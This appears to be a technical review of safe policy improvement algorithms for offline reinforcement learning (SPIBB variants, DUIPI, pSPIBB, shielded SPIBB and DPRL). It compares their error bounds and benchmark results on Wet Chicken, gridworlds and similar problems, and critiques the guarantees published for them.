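The improvement was small for the amount of data. The optimal policy scores 43.1, which is 13.6 points above the baseline. In their worst 1% of runs with 100,000 steps, the three methods gained between 4% and 10% of that difference. With a million steps, an average of 40,000 visits to each of the 25 cells, the Hoeffding version gained 19%, the Maurer–Pontil version 43% and DUIPI 63%.

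The guarantee for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is also weak in absolute terms. Its guaranteed minimum of 21.5 is only 0.8 above the uniform random policy's score of 20.7 on this river. A stricter setting of ε = 0.005 raises the minimum to 25.5 but lowers the 1%-CVaR after a million steps to 30.9 with Hoeffding and 33.2 with Maurer–Pontil.

Requiring more certainty lowers the scores much less than requiring a smaller loss. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced the same two scores only to 31.9 and 34.9. The failure probability δ appears inside a logarithm, so making it ten times smaller increases the Hoeffding errors by about 11%, whereas halving ε halves how much the policy can change in each state.

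### Two ways to measure the error

Both versions of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB have the same guarantee, so the difference in their results comes entirely from the error function. The Hoeffding version uses the first of Soft-SPIBB's two error formulas, in which only the count differs from one state-action pair to another. It has to allow for the worst case, in which each return is either the highest or the lowest possible. Returns on the river vary much less than that. The Maurer–Pontil version measures the variation in the data:

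e(s, a) = 2 × [ √( 2 Var × log(4 |S| |A| / δ) / N ) + 7 log(4 |S| |A| / δ) / (3(N − 1)) ]

where Var is the sample variance of the returns after dividing them by 2G_max. The second term is the price of estimating the variance. It is large for small counts but shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the first term shrinks only with the square root.

The next table compares the two for Wet Chicken at δ = 0.01, assuming returns have a standard deviation of 8, a tenth of their range. The errors are fractions of G_max.

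| Count | Hoeffding | Maurer–Pontil |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

Under this assumption, Maurer–Pontil becomes the better choice at about 200 observations. This fits the published results, where the two versions are equal up to 10,000 steps and then diverge. It may also explain why the same change made no significant difference in the performance-tuned comparison.

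These errors explain why progress was so slow. After a million steps, a cell with an average number of visits has about 33,600 observations of the baseline's preferred action and 1,600 of each other action. With ε = 0.01, the Hoeffding version can move at most 7 percentage points of probability from the preferred action to another one, and the Maurer–Pontil version about 16. Even if another action is better in such a cell, the new policy must still take the baseline's preferred action more than two thirds of the time.

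The Maurer–Pontil version needs a value for G_max to compute the errors. On the river, this value is known exactly. Elsewhere, Scholl and colleagues suggest either R_max / (1 − γ), which is safe but often too high, or half the range of the observed returns. Half the range is, if anything, too low, which makes the errors larger and the algorithm more cautious.

Both inequalities also require independent returns, but in a river task that never ends, returns that begin a few steps apart share most of their rewards. Scholl therefore used a return only if enough steps had passed since the last one used for the same state-action pair. He required the discount over the gap to fall to 0.01, which takes 90 steps at γ = 0.95. With skipping, the Maurer–Pontil version became more cautious but still outperformed the Hoeffding version without skipping.

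The effect may be small partly because the rare actions are the limiting factor. In an average cell, the baseline takes a given non-preferred action about once in 625 steps, so most observations of these actions are already far apart. The 2022 paper doesn't mention skipping returns in its account of the test, so its figures probably include overlapping returns, for which the theorem does not strictly hold.

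### The approximations behind DUIPI's bound

DUIPI is the only method in the test whose guaranteed minimum rises with the data. That minimum equals the baseline's performance at 100,000 steps and exceeds it by 7.7 points at 500,000. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB can never guarantee an improvement, because its allowed loss is a fixed positive number.

The bound is the policy's estimated performance minus ξ standard deviations. In *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Schneegass, Hans and Udluft assume that the true value follows a normal distribution around the estimate. Under this assumption, the true value is above the bound with 99% probability when ξ is 2.33. The standard deviation is also approximate, because DUIPI treats the value as a linear function of the estimated transition probabilities, ignores the correlations between them, and starts from a prior distribution over the transitions.

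None of this is a proof, and the bound fails in the left-or-right example. When both tries to the right succeed, DUIPI with ξ = 2.33 goes right and reports a minimum performance of 0.95 − 2.33 × 0.116 = 0.68, although the true performance is 0.30. This happens in 9% of datasets with two tries to the right, but the bound is supposed to fail in only 1%.

On Wet Chicken, DUIPI's approximations seem to make its bound conservative, since ignoring correlations overstates the uncertainty. On another problem they could understate it, so the absence of violations on Wet Chicken is weak evidence of how the bound would perform elsewhere.

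The exaggerated uncertainty also explains DUIPI's slow start. On datasets of up to 50,000 steps, it reproduced the baseline without the random actions, which scores 29.7. At 99.9% confidence, it did so on every dataset below 500,000 steps. Its 1%-CVaR at 500,000 steps also fell from 37.7 to 35.4, while the result at a million steps stayed the same.

### Why zero violations is a sign of loose bounds

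A guarantee with δ = 0.01 allows about 100 violations in 10,000 runs, but none occurred. If the true violation rate were 0.03%, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%, so the actual rate is probably at least 30 times lower than the guarantee allows. Scholl and colleagues also conclude that the bounds may be too loose.

The guarantee for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is loose for three reasons. The proof requires the error limits for all 125 state-action pairs to hold at once. It assumes that the errors use up the whole budget at every visit to every state, always in the harmful direction. It also leaves out the improvement that the observed returns predict. Scholl tried to tighten the guarantee by including the predicted gain in the starting state, which the policy is certain to visit at least once. The largest gain was about 0.27, which lowers the allowed loss from 8 to 7.73.

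A loose guarantee is harmless to a user who only wants to avoid losses, but it limits improvement because the user has to choose a far smaller ε than the problem requires. In the tuned comparison on the same river, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB ran with an ε of 1 instead of 0.01, and its performance in its worst runs was still among the best of the nine algorithms. One could measure the lost improvement by finding the largest ε at which fewer than 1% of runs lose more than 8 points and comparing the resulting policies with those at ε = 0.01.

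## Tighter bounds tested on three benchmarks

Π_b-SPIBB needed about two million observations per state-action pair on Wet Chicken partly because its bound assumes that any action might lead to any state. In 2023, Wienhöft and colleagues derived two bounds that eliminate most of this data requirement. They kept the SPIBB algorithm and changed only the formula relating the threshold N∧ to the allowed loss ζ.

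### Where the standard bound wastes data

The standard bound is looser than necessary because its logarithm contains the factor 2^|S|. A move on the gridworld has at most four outcomes, but the algorithm isn't given this limit in advance, so the bound allows for all 25 states.

With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the logarithm is 24.9, and 17.3 of that comes from 2^25. With 100 states it is 78.3, of which 69.3 comes from 2^100. The threshold therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of states, even if each action still has only a few outcomes.

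### Splitting each action into two-way choices

Wienhöft and colleagues rewrite the MDP so that no action has more than two possible next states. A gridworld move (75% in the intended direction, 5% in the opposite one and 10% to each side) becomes three choices:

1. The agent moves in the intended direction (75%) or enters a new, auxiliary state that stands for "anything else" (25%).
2. From there it moves in the opposite direction (0.05/0.25 = 20%) or enters a second auxiliary state (80%).
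3. From the second auxiliary state it moves left or right, with probability 50% each.

The chance of moving right is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10, as before. The auxiliary states give no reward, have one action each and apply no discount, so every policy performs exactly as it did in the original MDP.

The same rewriting works on the dataset. An observed move to the right becomes three observations: not the intended direction, not the opposite one, and then right. This adds no information, and the model estimated from the rewritten data gives every policy the same performance as the model estimated from the original data. The rewriting is needed only in the proof, so nobody has to carry it out.

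The cost is a larger number of states. An action with |S| outcomes needs |S| − 2 auxiliary states, which makes at most |S|²|A| states in total. Putting this number in place of |S| in the standard bound, and 2² in place of 2^|S|, changes the expression inside the logarithm to

2 × |S|²|A| × |A| × 2² / δ = 8|S|²|A|² / δ

The logarithm falls from 24.9 to 13.6 for 25 states and from 78.3 to 16.4 for 100 states. The new bound is at least as good as the old one whenever 2^|S| ≥ 4|S||A|, which holds for seven or more states when there are four actions.

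Three-way splits would give the same bound as two-way splits with fewer auxiliary states, while larger splits would do worse. Wienhöft and colleagues chose two-way splits because these allow a sharper estimate of the error.

One step in their proof looks incomplete. The proof treats the single action in each auxiliary state as bootstrapped and applies the error limit only to the first choice. But in the SPIBB argument, the limit has to cover everything that happens before the new policy's next free choice, including the later splits. These rest on fewer observations than the first choice, because out of 100 moves, only about 25 reach the first auxiliary state and 20 the second.

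With four outcomes, the two-way limit happens to be large enough to cover the total error of a single move. With four actions, δ = 0.1 and 60 equally likely next states, the typical total error is larger than the limit. The theorem may still be true for such problems, since it is loose elsewhere, but the printed argument doesn't seem to prove it for them.

### Beta intervals for each choice

Suppose an event has two possible outcomes, and the first has an unknown probability p. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, then after the first outcome occurs k₁ times and the second k₂ times, p follows a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. Cutting a small probability off each end of this distribution leaves an interval that very probably contains p. The standard approach uses a general inequality instead, which gives a wider interval.

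The interval is widest when the two outcomes are equally common. Wienhöft and colleagues use that worst case, so the threshold can be calculated before anyone sees the data. Leaving out the improvement that the estimated model predicts, the three thresholds are:

**Standard SPIBB:** N∧ = 32V_max² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

**Two-successor:** N∧ = 32V_max² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × log(8|S|²|A|² / δ)

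**Beta:** the smallest N∧ for which [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × [1 − 2q] ≤ ζ

Here q is the δ / (2|S|²|A|²) quantile of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to N∧/2 + 1. The beta threshold has no closed formula, but a binary search finds it quickly. One statement of the theorem omits the 2 in front of q, but the paper's table of formulas includes it, and the thresholds used in the experiments match the table.

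### Millions of observations instead of tens of millions

Wienhöft and colleagues compare the formulas on a hypothetical MDP with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1. They plot the thresholds against the number of states, and the formulas give these values:

| States | Standard | Two-successor | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 million | 17.4 million | 12.5 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 20.9 million | 15.9 million |
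| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 32.7 million | 27.4 million |

The saving is very large for large MDPs but modest for the small ones that SPI benchmarks use. The paper states that the standard and two-successor thresholds differ by a factor of ten at around 100 states, but its formulas give a factor of about five there and ten at about 250 states.

The experiments of 2019 to 2022 mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. For 25 states, the beta threshold is still more than 600,000 times the top of that range. An action that the baseline takes 5% of the time would reach it only after 250 million visits to its state. Wienhöft and colleagues say that such numbers are infeasible in practice.

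The new bounds would not make the direct test workable on Wet Chicken either. For Scholl and colleagues' target there (ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05), the beta threshold is still about 870,000, instead of 2.07 million.

With a fixed threshold, the tighter bounds reduce ζ instead, but the gain is smaller because ζ depends on the square root of the threshold. With 25 states and a large threshold, the beta formula divides ζ by about 1.6.

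### Matching the guarantees

At thresholds of several million, all three versions would simply return the baseline on any realistic dataset, and there would be nothing to compare. Wienhöft and colleagues therefore worked backwards:

1. Choose a feasible threshold for standard SPIBB.
2. Calculate the ζ that the standard bound gives for it.
3. Find the lower thresholds at which the two new bounds give the same ζ.
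4. Run the same SPIBB algorithm at all three thresholds.

V_max and γ cancel in step 3, so the matched thresholds depend only on the number of states, the number of actions and δ. The published values fit δ = 0.1. The last column below gives the error limit corresponding to the shared ζ. This limit is the square-root term in the standard bound.

| Benchmark | Standard | Two-successor | Beta | Shared error limit |
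|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 55 | 27 | 0.71 |
| Gridworld | 200 | 110 | 67 | 0.50 |
| Gridworld | 400 | 219 | 146 | 0.35 |
| Wet Chicken | 60 | 34 | 10 | 0.92 |
| Wet Chicken | 120 | 67 | 36 | 0.65 |
| Wet Chicken | 180 | 101 | 61 | 0.53 |
| Resource Gathering | 600 | 43 | 12 | 0.95 |
| Resource Gathering | 800 | 57 | 25 | 0.82 |
| Resource Gathering | 1,000 | 71 | 37 | 0.74 |

The two-successor bound helps most on Resource Gathering because that problem has 376 states. Barrett and Narayanan introduced the problem in 2008, and Engelen and colleagues describe its rules. A player moves around a five-by-five grid, picks up gems and gold, and carries them home. Some squares contain enemies, which attack with probability 0.1 when the player steps there. The state records the player's position, what they are carrying and what they have already collected, so there are many more states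 than the grid's 25 squares.

### Baselines and results

The gridworld experiments used the 2019 baseline, which has a performance of 0.4. For Wet Chicken, Wienhöft and colleagues trained a baseline policy with Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values by trial and error, and made its choices partly random with a softmax. This policy replaced the hand-written rule that steers for the middle of the river, so their results are not directly comparable with those of 2022.

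For Resource Gathering, they started from the optimal policy and, according to the paper, gave each non-optimal action a probability of 0.00001. That figure may be a misprint. Such a baseline would be almost optimal, and a state would need more than a million visits for a non-optimal action to pass even the lowest threshold of 12. Yet the paper reports that SPIBB improves on the baseline in all three benchmarks. When Engelen and colleagues, including one of the 2023 team, used the same benchmark in 2025, they moved a total of one fifth of the probability away from the optimal action. A figure of that size would fit the 2023 results better.

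Wienhöft and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times for every dataset size and reported the mean, the 10%-CVaR and the 1%-CVaR. They again presented the results as curves, without a table of scores. The dataset sizes range from tens to at least 100,000 on a logarithmic scale.

Both new versions reached near-optimal performance with less data than standard SPIBB on all three benchmarks, and the beta version needed the least. On the gridworld, it began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB needed.

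The dataset shrinks by a factor of two, which is less than the ratio of the thresholds, between 2.7 and 3.7 on the gridworld. Wienhöft and colleagues say that this ratio carries over to the dataset size only roughly.

Basic RL was again unreliable, with its CVaR falling well below the baseline at several dataset sizes in every benchmark. The paper reports no such drops for the SPIBB versions, but it gives no count of runs that fell below the baseline for any method.

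### What equal guarantees mean when the guarantee is empty

All three versions run the same algorithm, so the experiment compares high and low thresholds. It confirms that SPIBB improves sooner at a lower threshold. A user could get the same benefit by choosing a lower threshold by hand, as Laroche and colleagues had already done. They found SPIBB safe on this gridworld at a threshold of 20, which is lower than any of the three beta thresholds tested on it.

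The justification for lowering the threshold is that the guarantee stays the same, but on all three benchmarks that guarantee allows a loss, ζ, larger than any that could occur. On the gridworld, ζ is 80 times the error limit, so it is 56 at the first setting and 28 at the strictest, while the largest possible loss is 0.4. On Wet Chicken, with the V_max of 20 that Scholl and colleagues used, ζ is between about 850 and 1,470, while returns range only from 0 to 80. On Resource Gathering, the error limit is above 0.5, which for any discount factor makes ζ larger than 2V_max, the greatest possible difference between two returns.

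The experiments therefore can't test whether the new bounds are correct, or whether the lower thresholds are as safe as the higher ones. The CVaR curves give some evidence about safety, but only for the three problems and nine sets of thresholds tested.

Matching the guarantees in this range also overstates the beta bound's advantage over the standard bound, because that advantage is larger at small thresholds than at the thresholds a meaningful guarantee would need.

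| Benchmark | Standard threshold divided by beta threshold, in the experiments | The same ratio at very large thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 2.7 to 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Wet Chicken | 3.0 to 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Resource Gathering | 27 to 50 | 18 |

A beta interval for a probability can never be wider than 1, whereas the standard error limit has no maximum. On the gridworld, standard SPIBB with a threshold of 20 has a ζ of about 126, while the beta formula gives a ζ of 80 even at a threshold of zero. Matching the two would set the beta threshold to zero, which turns SPIBB into Basic RL, supposedly with no loss of safety. This happens on the gridworld and Wet Chicken for any standard threshold below about 50, and on Resource Gathering below about 540. That may be why the experiments start at 100, 60 and 600 instead of the usual 5 to 20.

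The ceiling of 1 also suggests a mistake in the bound at small thresholds. Two probability distributions can differ by up to 2 in total, and the width of the interval limits this difference only if the observed frequency lies in the middle of the interval. At the Wet Chicken threshold of 10, for example, the error limit is 0.92 and should fail for a given pair with a probability of about six in a million. But if an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability, all ten observations will show the same cell in 0.2% of datasets. The estimated probabilities are then 1 and 0 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, a total error of 1, which exceeds the limit.

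The problem disappears as the threshold grows, because the observed frequency is then close to the middle of its interval. It doesn't affect the comparison at thresholds in the millions, but at 10 or 12 the beta version falls slightly short of the guarantee it was matched to.

### Bounds and practice since 2023

In July 2025, Engelen and colleagues called the beta bound the best known for SPIBB. With a threshold of 200, it still allowed a loss of about 2,895 on Taxi, a 501-state problem about picking up a passenger.

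The standard and two-successor bounds both depend on the total number of state-action pairs in the MDP, including those the policy will never change. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) proposes a different algorithm, DPRL, whose bound depends only on the part of the problem that the baseline visited more than N∧ times. This helps most when the baseline visits only a small part of a large problem. The advantage shrinks when the dataset is large and covers the actions evenly.

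Neither line of work has changed how people choose thresholds. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still wrote that a tight guarantee needs a prohibitively large amount of data. They set the threshold N∧ by hand, to 7 for Wet Chicken and 3 for their other three benchmarks.

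## Adding known structure or a safety shield

Wienhöft and colleagues lowered the threshold N∧ without requiring new information from the user. Two later studies gave SPIBB extra knowledge about the problem. In July 2025, Engelen and colleagues supplied known relations between transition probabilities, so data from one state can count towards another. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues supplied a list of states to avoid and built a filter, called a shield, that blocks actions too likely to lead to one of them.

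### Counting data from other states

On a slippery grid, every move may have the same unknown probability of slipping. Standard SPIBB still estimates this probability separately for each state-action pair. Engelen and colleagues describe such problems as parametric MDPs, in which each transition probability is given by a known formula, such as p or (1 − p)/3, but the value of p is unknown.

Their algorithm, pSPIBB, groups the state-action pairs that have the same set of formulas and adds up their data:

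P̂(s′ | s, a) = (occurrences of the matching outcome in the whole group) / (total count of the group)

A pair is bootstrapped only if the total count of its group is below N∧. The rest of SPIBB stays the same.

Suppose moving up in one cell worked as intended in 24 of 30 tries, and moving right in another cell worked in one of three tries. Standard SPIBB estimates success rates of 0.80 and 0.33, and it follows the baseline for the second move because three tries is below its threshold of 20. If the two moves have the same formulas, pSPIBB combines the tries, estimates a success rate of 25/33, or 0.76, for both moves, and treats both as sufficiently sampled.

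pSPIBB pools data from two actions only if their whole sets of probability formulas match. For example, it keeps the data separate if one action has outcomes with probabilities x and 1 − x and another has x, y and 1 − x − y, even though both depend on x.

### Removing actions that cannot be optimal

A second technique needs no data, only the rewards and a list of each action's possible outcomes. For every state, it calculates the return from the best actions under the worst possible outcomes and under the best possible outcomes. It then removes any action whose best possible return is lower than the return the decision-maker can guarantee from that state. In one of the paper's examples, the decision-maker can guarantee a return of 0, while another action returns about −182 at best, so the technique removes that action. SPIBB can then stop copying the baseline's probability for that action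 without needing data on it.

Engelen and colleagues also tried a more exact version that reasons directly about the formulas. One solver took six hours to determine that it could not remove any state-action pair from the gridworld, and another had returned no answer after 12 hours. They left this version out of the comparison.

### Results of July 2025

The baselines start from the optimal policy and move a fixed share of probability from the optimal action to the others.

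| Benchmark | States | Actions | Parameters | Share moved | Less data needed because of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | Pooling, by a factor of more than 100 |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 | Pooling |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | 1/20 | Pooling, by a factor of more than 100 |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | 1/20 | Removed actions, by a factor of up to about 100 |
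| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | 1/20 | Both, with the largest gain from combining them |

The factors are read from curves over 1,024 runs, mostly with a threshold of 200. The Taxi result is the hardest to interpret because its 300 parameters are the probabilities of different starting positions and don't describe how the taxi moves.

A rough calculation gives the same gridworld figure. The baseline takes each non-optimal action about a sixth of the time, so standard SPIBB needs about 1,200 visits to a cell to observe such an action 200 times. Even with visits spread evenly over 25 cells, that is 30,000 moves. Nearly all moves on this grid depend on the same p, so pSPIBB needs only about 200 moves, or 150 times fewer.

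However, the threshold of 200 exaggerates pSPIBB's advantage. Laroche and colleagues found SPIBB safe at a threshold of 20 on a similar grid. By the same calculation, standard SPIBB needs 3,000 moves at that threshold, only 15 times as many as pSPIBB needs at a threshold of 200.

Engelen and colleagues did not run the 2023 variants and used the beta bound only to calculate ζ. For a grid of this size, the beta version lowers the threshold from 200 to 67, or about 10,000 moves by the same count. Pooling therefore seems to save much more data than the tighter bound on this problem. The two can also be combined, because pooling raises the counts and the beta bound lowers the threshold.

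### Why pooling made some of the worst runs worse

In the three environments where some runs performed worse than the baseline (Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors), pSPIBB fell further below it than standard SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues explain that one wrong estimate in pSPIBB affects many state-action pairs.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent chooses the play that beats the player's previous one with probability 0.4, and each of the other two with probability 0.3. The best reply earns an average of 0.1 per round, the next best earns 0 and the worst loses 0.1. Apart from the first round, there are only three distributions to learn, one for each previous play. Just after a group passes a threshold of 200, the wrong reply looks best in about one dataset in six, and pSPIBB then gives that reply in every round that follows the same play. At a threshold of 1,000,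 the chance is about 1%. This agrees with the finding that the higher threshold suppressed the losses while keeping the gain in data efficiency.

At either threshold, no algorithm could have lost more than ζ. The best and worst policies differ by only 0.2 per round, or roughly 4 over the whole game, while ζ is about 19 even at the higher threshold.

The paper argues that pooling preserves SPIBB's guarantee because it only merges identical random experiments. The merged experiments have the same transition probabilities, but what happens afterwards differs. SPIBB's proof requires N∧ examples of what follows an action in a given state, and a pooled count can come almost entirely from other states.

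Adding one step to the left-or-right example shows the problem. Choosing a direction now leads to a left or right room, with the same small chance of slipping and having to choose again. The chance of reaching the goal is 0.6 from the left room and 0.3 from the right room. The 20 passes contain at least 20 choices of direction, and each choice counts for both directions. At any threshold up to 20, pSPIBB therefore treats going right as well sampled, although only two passes entered the right room. Both reached the goal, so pSPIBB always goes right, and its performance falls from about 0.57 to 0.30. Standard SPIBB with a threshold of 5 would return the baseline.

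More data and a higher threshold do not fix this. Suppose the baseline goes right once in ten million passes on average, and the dataset holds ten million passes. In 37% of datasets, exactly one pass goes right, and that pass succeeds 30% of the time. So in about 11% of datasets, pSPIBB switches to a policy that is nearly 0.3 worse, even with N∧ at ten million. The standard bound allows a loss of only about 0.11 at that threshold (for γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05), so the guarantee fails more than twice as often as the 5% that δ allows. The problem should not arise on the gridworld, where data for the later moves is pooled too.

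### If the known relations are wrong

Suppose the user says that two moves succeed equally often, but their true rates are 0.9 and 0.5. With 900 observations of the first and 100 of the second, pSPIBB will estimate about 0.86 for both. More data in the same proportions will not correct the second estimate, and the pooled count of 1,000 removes the protection that SPIBB would otherwise provide. A wrong list of possible outcomes can also do lasting harm, because the pruning step may delete the optimal action before the algorithm uses any data.

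Engelen and colleagues tested neither kind of error. A user could compare the success rates within each group before pooling them, but this would miss errors involving actions with little data.

Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, used the fact that some features of a state change independently of others. Their bound grows with the number of parameters needed to describe this structure instead of the number of states. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) covers the case where the user does not know which features are independent. Engelen and colleagues suggest combining their methods with such structure learning in future work.

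### Building a shield from data

Shields for reinforcement learning usually calculate risk from a known model. Galesloot and colleagues calculate it from the dataset, but the user still has to specify the unsafe states, the target states and the transitions that can occur. The method has three steps:

1. Put an interval around each estimated transition probability, with a half-width of √( log(2/δ_T) / (2N(s, a)) ). Here δ_T is 0.1 divided by the number of possible transitions, so that all the intervals should hold at once with a probability of at least 90%.
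2. For each action, calculate the chance of reaching a target before any unsafe state. Assume the least favourable probabilities within the intervals, but the best possible actions afterwards.
3. Allow the action if this chance is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.

If no action in a state qualifies, the shield allows the one that comes closest and any others within a small margin of it.

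The theorem behind the shield assumes that some action always qualifies, which is unlikely with little data. For random MDPs with 50 states, an interval based on N observations has a half-width of about 2.2/√N, so with four observations it covers every possible probability. Even an action that led straight to the goal in all 100 tries has a worst-case success rate of only about 0.68 if the other outcomes count as failures, below the 0.8 that θ = 0.2 requires. On small datasets, the shield must therefore often have picked the least bad action without a guarantee, though the paper doesn't report how often.

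The intervals also have a smaller flaw, which means the stated 90% is not strictly proven. Their width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to plain observed averages, but their centres include imaginary observations. On the random MDPs, every action gets 16 of these, spread evenly over its four outcomes. If an action has 16 real observations that all had the same outcome, the estimated probability of that outcome is 0.625 instead of 1, a shift of about two thirds of the interval's half-width.

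### Two kinds of safety

The shield blocks actions based only on the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, even if the baseline takes those actions often. The SPI criterion is instead based on returns, so a policy can satisfy either requirement and fail the other.

The accepted risk θ also applies to each action separately, not to the whole policy. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state 19% of the time, and the decision-maker could otherwise avoid all further risk. A shield with θ = 0.2 allows this action. If the same choice recurs at every step, a policy that takes the action ten times in a row reaches an unsafe state with probability 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield does not account for risks already taken, which keeps the calculation manageable.

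### Adding the shield to SPIBB

Shielded SPIBB sets the probability of every blocked action in the baseline policy to zero and divides the removed probability equally among the allowed actions. It then runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline and treats the blocked actions as bootstrapped, so their probability stays at zero.

The table applies this to the earlier four-action example, on the assumption that the shield blocks action 4.

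| Action | Estimated value | Bootstrapped by count | Baseline | Π_b-SPIBB | Shielded baseline | Shielded SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0.40 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | no | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4 (blocked) | 4 | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

In this example, the shielded baseline scores lower than the original. Shielded SPIBB aims to do no worse than the shielded baseline, so it isn't guaranteed to match the policy already in use. The guarantee relative to the shielded baseline is also doubtful, because SPIBB's proof requires that the baseline collected the data. Here the original baseline collected it, and the new policy takes the rarely tried action 1 more often than it appears in the data.

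### Results of May 2026

Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and DUIPI with their shielded versions, using 1,000 runs per setting. They always estimated the baseline from the data. The baselines mix a sensible policy with a uniform random one, and the random part is large.

| Benchmark | States | Threshold N∧ | Accepted risk θ | Random share of baseline | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
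| Random MDPs | 50 | 3 | 0.2 | 50% | Five traps |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 7 | 0.2 | 95% | The waterfall |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 3 | 0.2 | 50% | Holes in the ice |
| Pacman | About 118,000 | 3 | 0.01 | 50% | Contact with a ghost |

On small datasets, the shielded versions generally did better on average and in the worst 1% of runs, with larger gains in the worst runs. The difference shrank as the datasets grew, and with enough data both versions performed similarly. The largest effect was on Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

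On Frozen Lake, shielded policies learned from small datasets mostly avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The shield permits this because it requires only that the goal stay reachable if later actions are good. The unshielded policies also never reached the goal, and some of their actions led into holes.

The shielded baseline sometimes got worse as the dataset grew. More data narrows the intervals, so more actions pass the same θ, including some that lower the return. The experiments kept θ fixed at values chosen to suit small datasets.

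The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shield from the effect of the information given to it. Unshielded SPIBB gets no list of possible transitions, so its estimated model assigns a trap zero probability until the data contain a fall into it. The threshold of 3 is also low. Nadjahi and colleagues used 10 on random MDPs, and Simão and colleagues used 7 with an estimated baseline. A higher threshold might have prevented some of the bad unshielded runs without extra knowledge. The study also didn't test strong baselines, which have fewer dangerous actions to remove.

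Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by whether a policy's return is negative, since only unsafe states have negative rewards. A negative return proves that a policy can reach an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive return might also reach one. They had the true models, so they could have calculated the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state.

### If the shield's information is wrong

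If the user leaves a hazard off the list of unsafe states, the shield treats it as an ordinary state, and more data will not reveal the mistake. Leaving out a possible transition is just as serious, because the shield then gives it zero probability, but this error is easier to notice because the transition may appear in the dataset. Listing a transition that cannot happen mostly makes the shield more cautious.

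Galesloot and colleagues did not test any of these errors, but they do discuss badly calibrated intervals, which make the shield too strict if they are too wide and hide real dangers if they are too narrow.

### Other comparisons with SPIBB in 2025 and 2026

Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, address computing time rather than data. They use tree search to approximate SPIBB's policy on problems too large for the standard algorithm, and prove that the approximation converges to SPIBB's policy as the number of simulations grows. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses SPIBB's fallback rule to train game-playing agents. The rule did better than naive use of offline data but performed poorly compared with the original training method, which collects fresh data for each player.

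The most direct new comparison is with DPRL, introduced in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, May 2025). DPRL changes the policy in a state only if some action there has at least N∧ observations and an average observed return no lower than the state's overall average, and it then chooses among such actions. In all other states it defers to the original decision-maker, so it never needs the baseline's probabilities.

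In the original left-or-right example with a threshold of 5, only the left action has enough data. Its observed average is 0.61, below the overall average of 0.65, so DPRL defers to the baseline. If both tries to the right had failed, the overall average would have been 0.55, and DPRL would always go left, which is optimal. Π_b-SPIBB returns the baseline in both cases.

The test used a ten-by-ten gridworld with 10 to 500 trajectories and 500 random datasets. The baseline was a "careless" expert, optimal except in a few states where it chose the worst action 90% of the time. With N∧ = 20 for both methods, DPRL matched SPIBB's mean and had a better CVaR. SPIBB's CVaR fell when SPIBB had to estimate the baseline, as Simão and colleagues had found in 2020 for small datasets. The careless expert suits DPRL well because it repeats its mistakes often enough to leave plenty of data about them, and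 DPRL needs to make only a few confident corrections.

DPRL's guarantee is tighter than SPIBB's but still too loose to be useful at this threshold. If 100 state-action pairs meet the threshold, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, DPRL's bound allows a loss of about 12 times V_max, compared with about 225 times for the standard SPIBB bound. DPRL's theory assumes non-negative rewards, so no policy can lose more than V_max.
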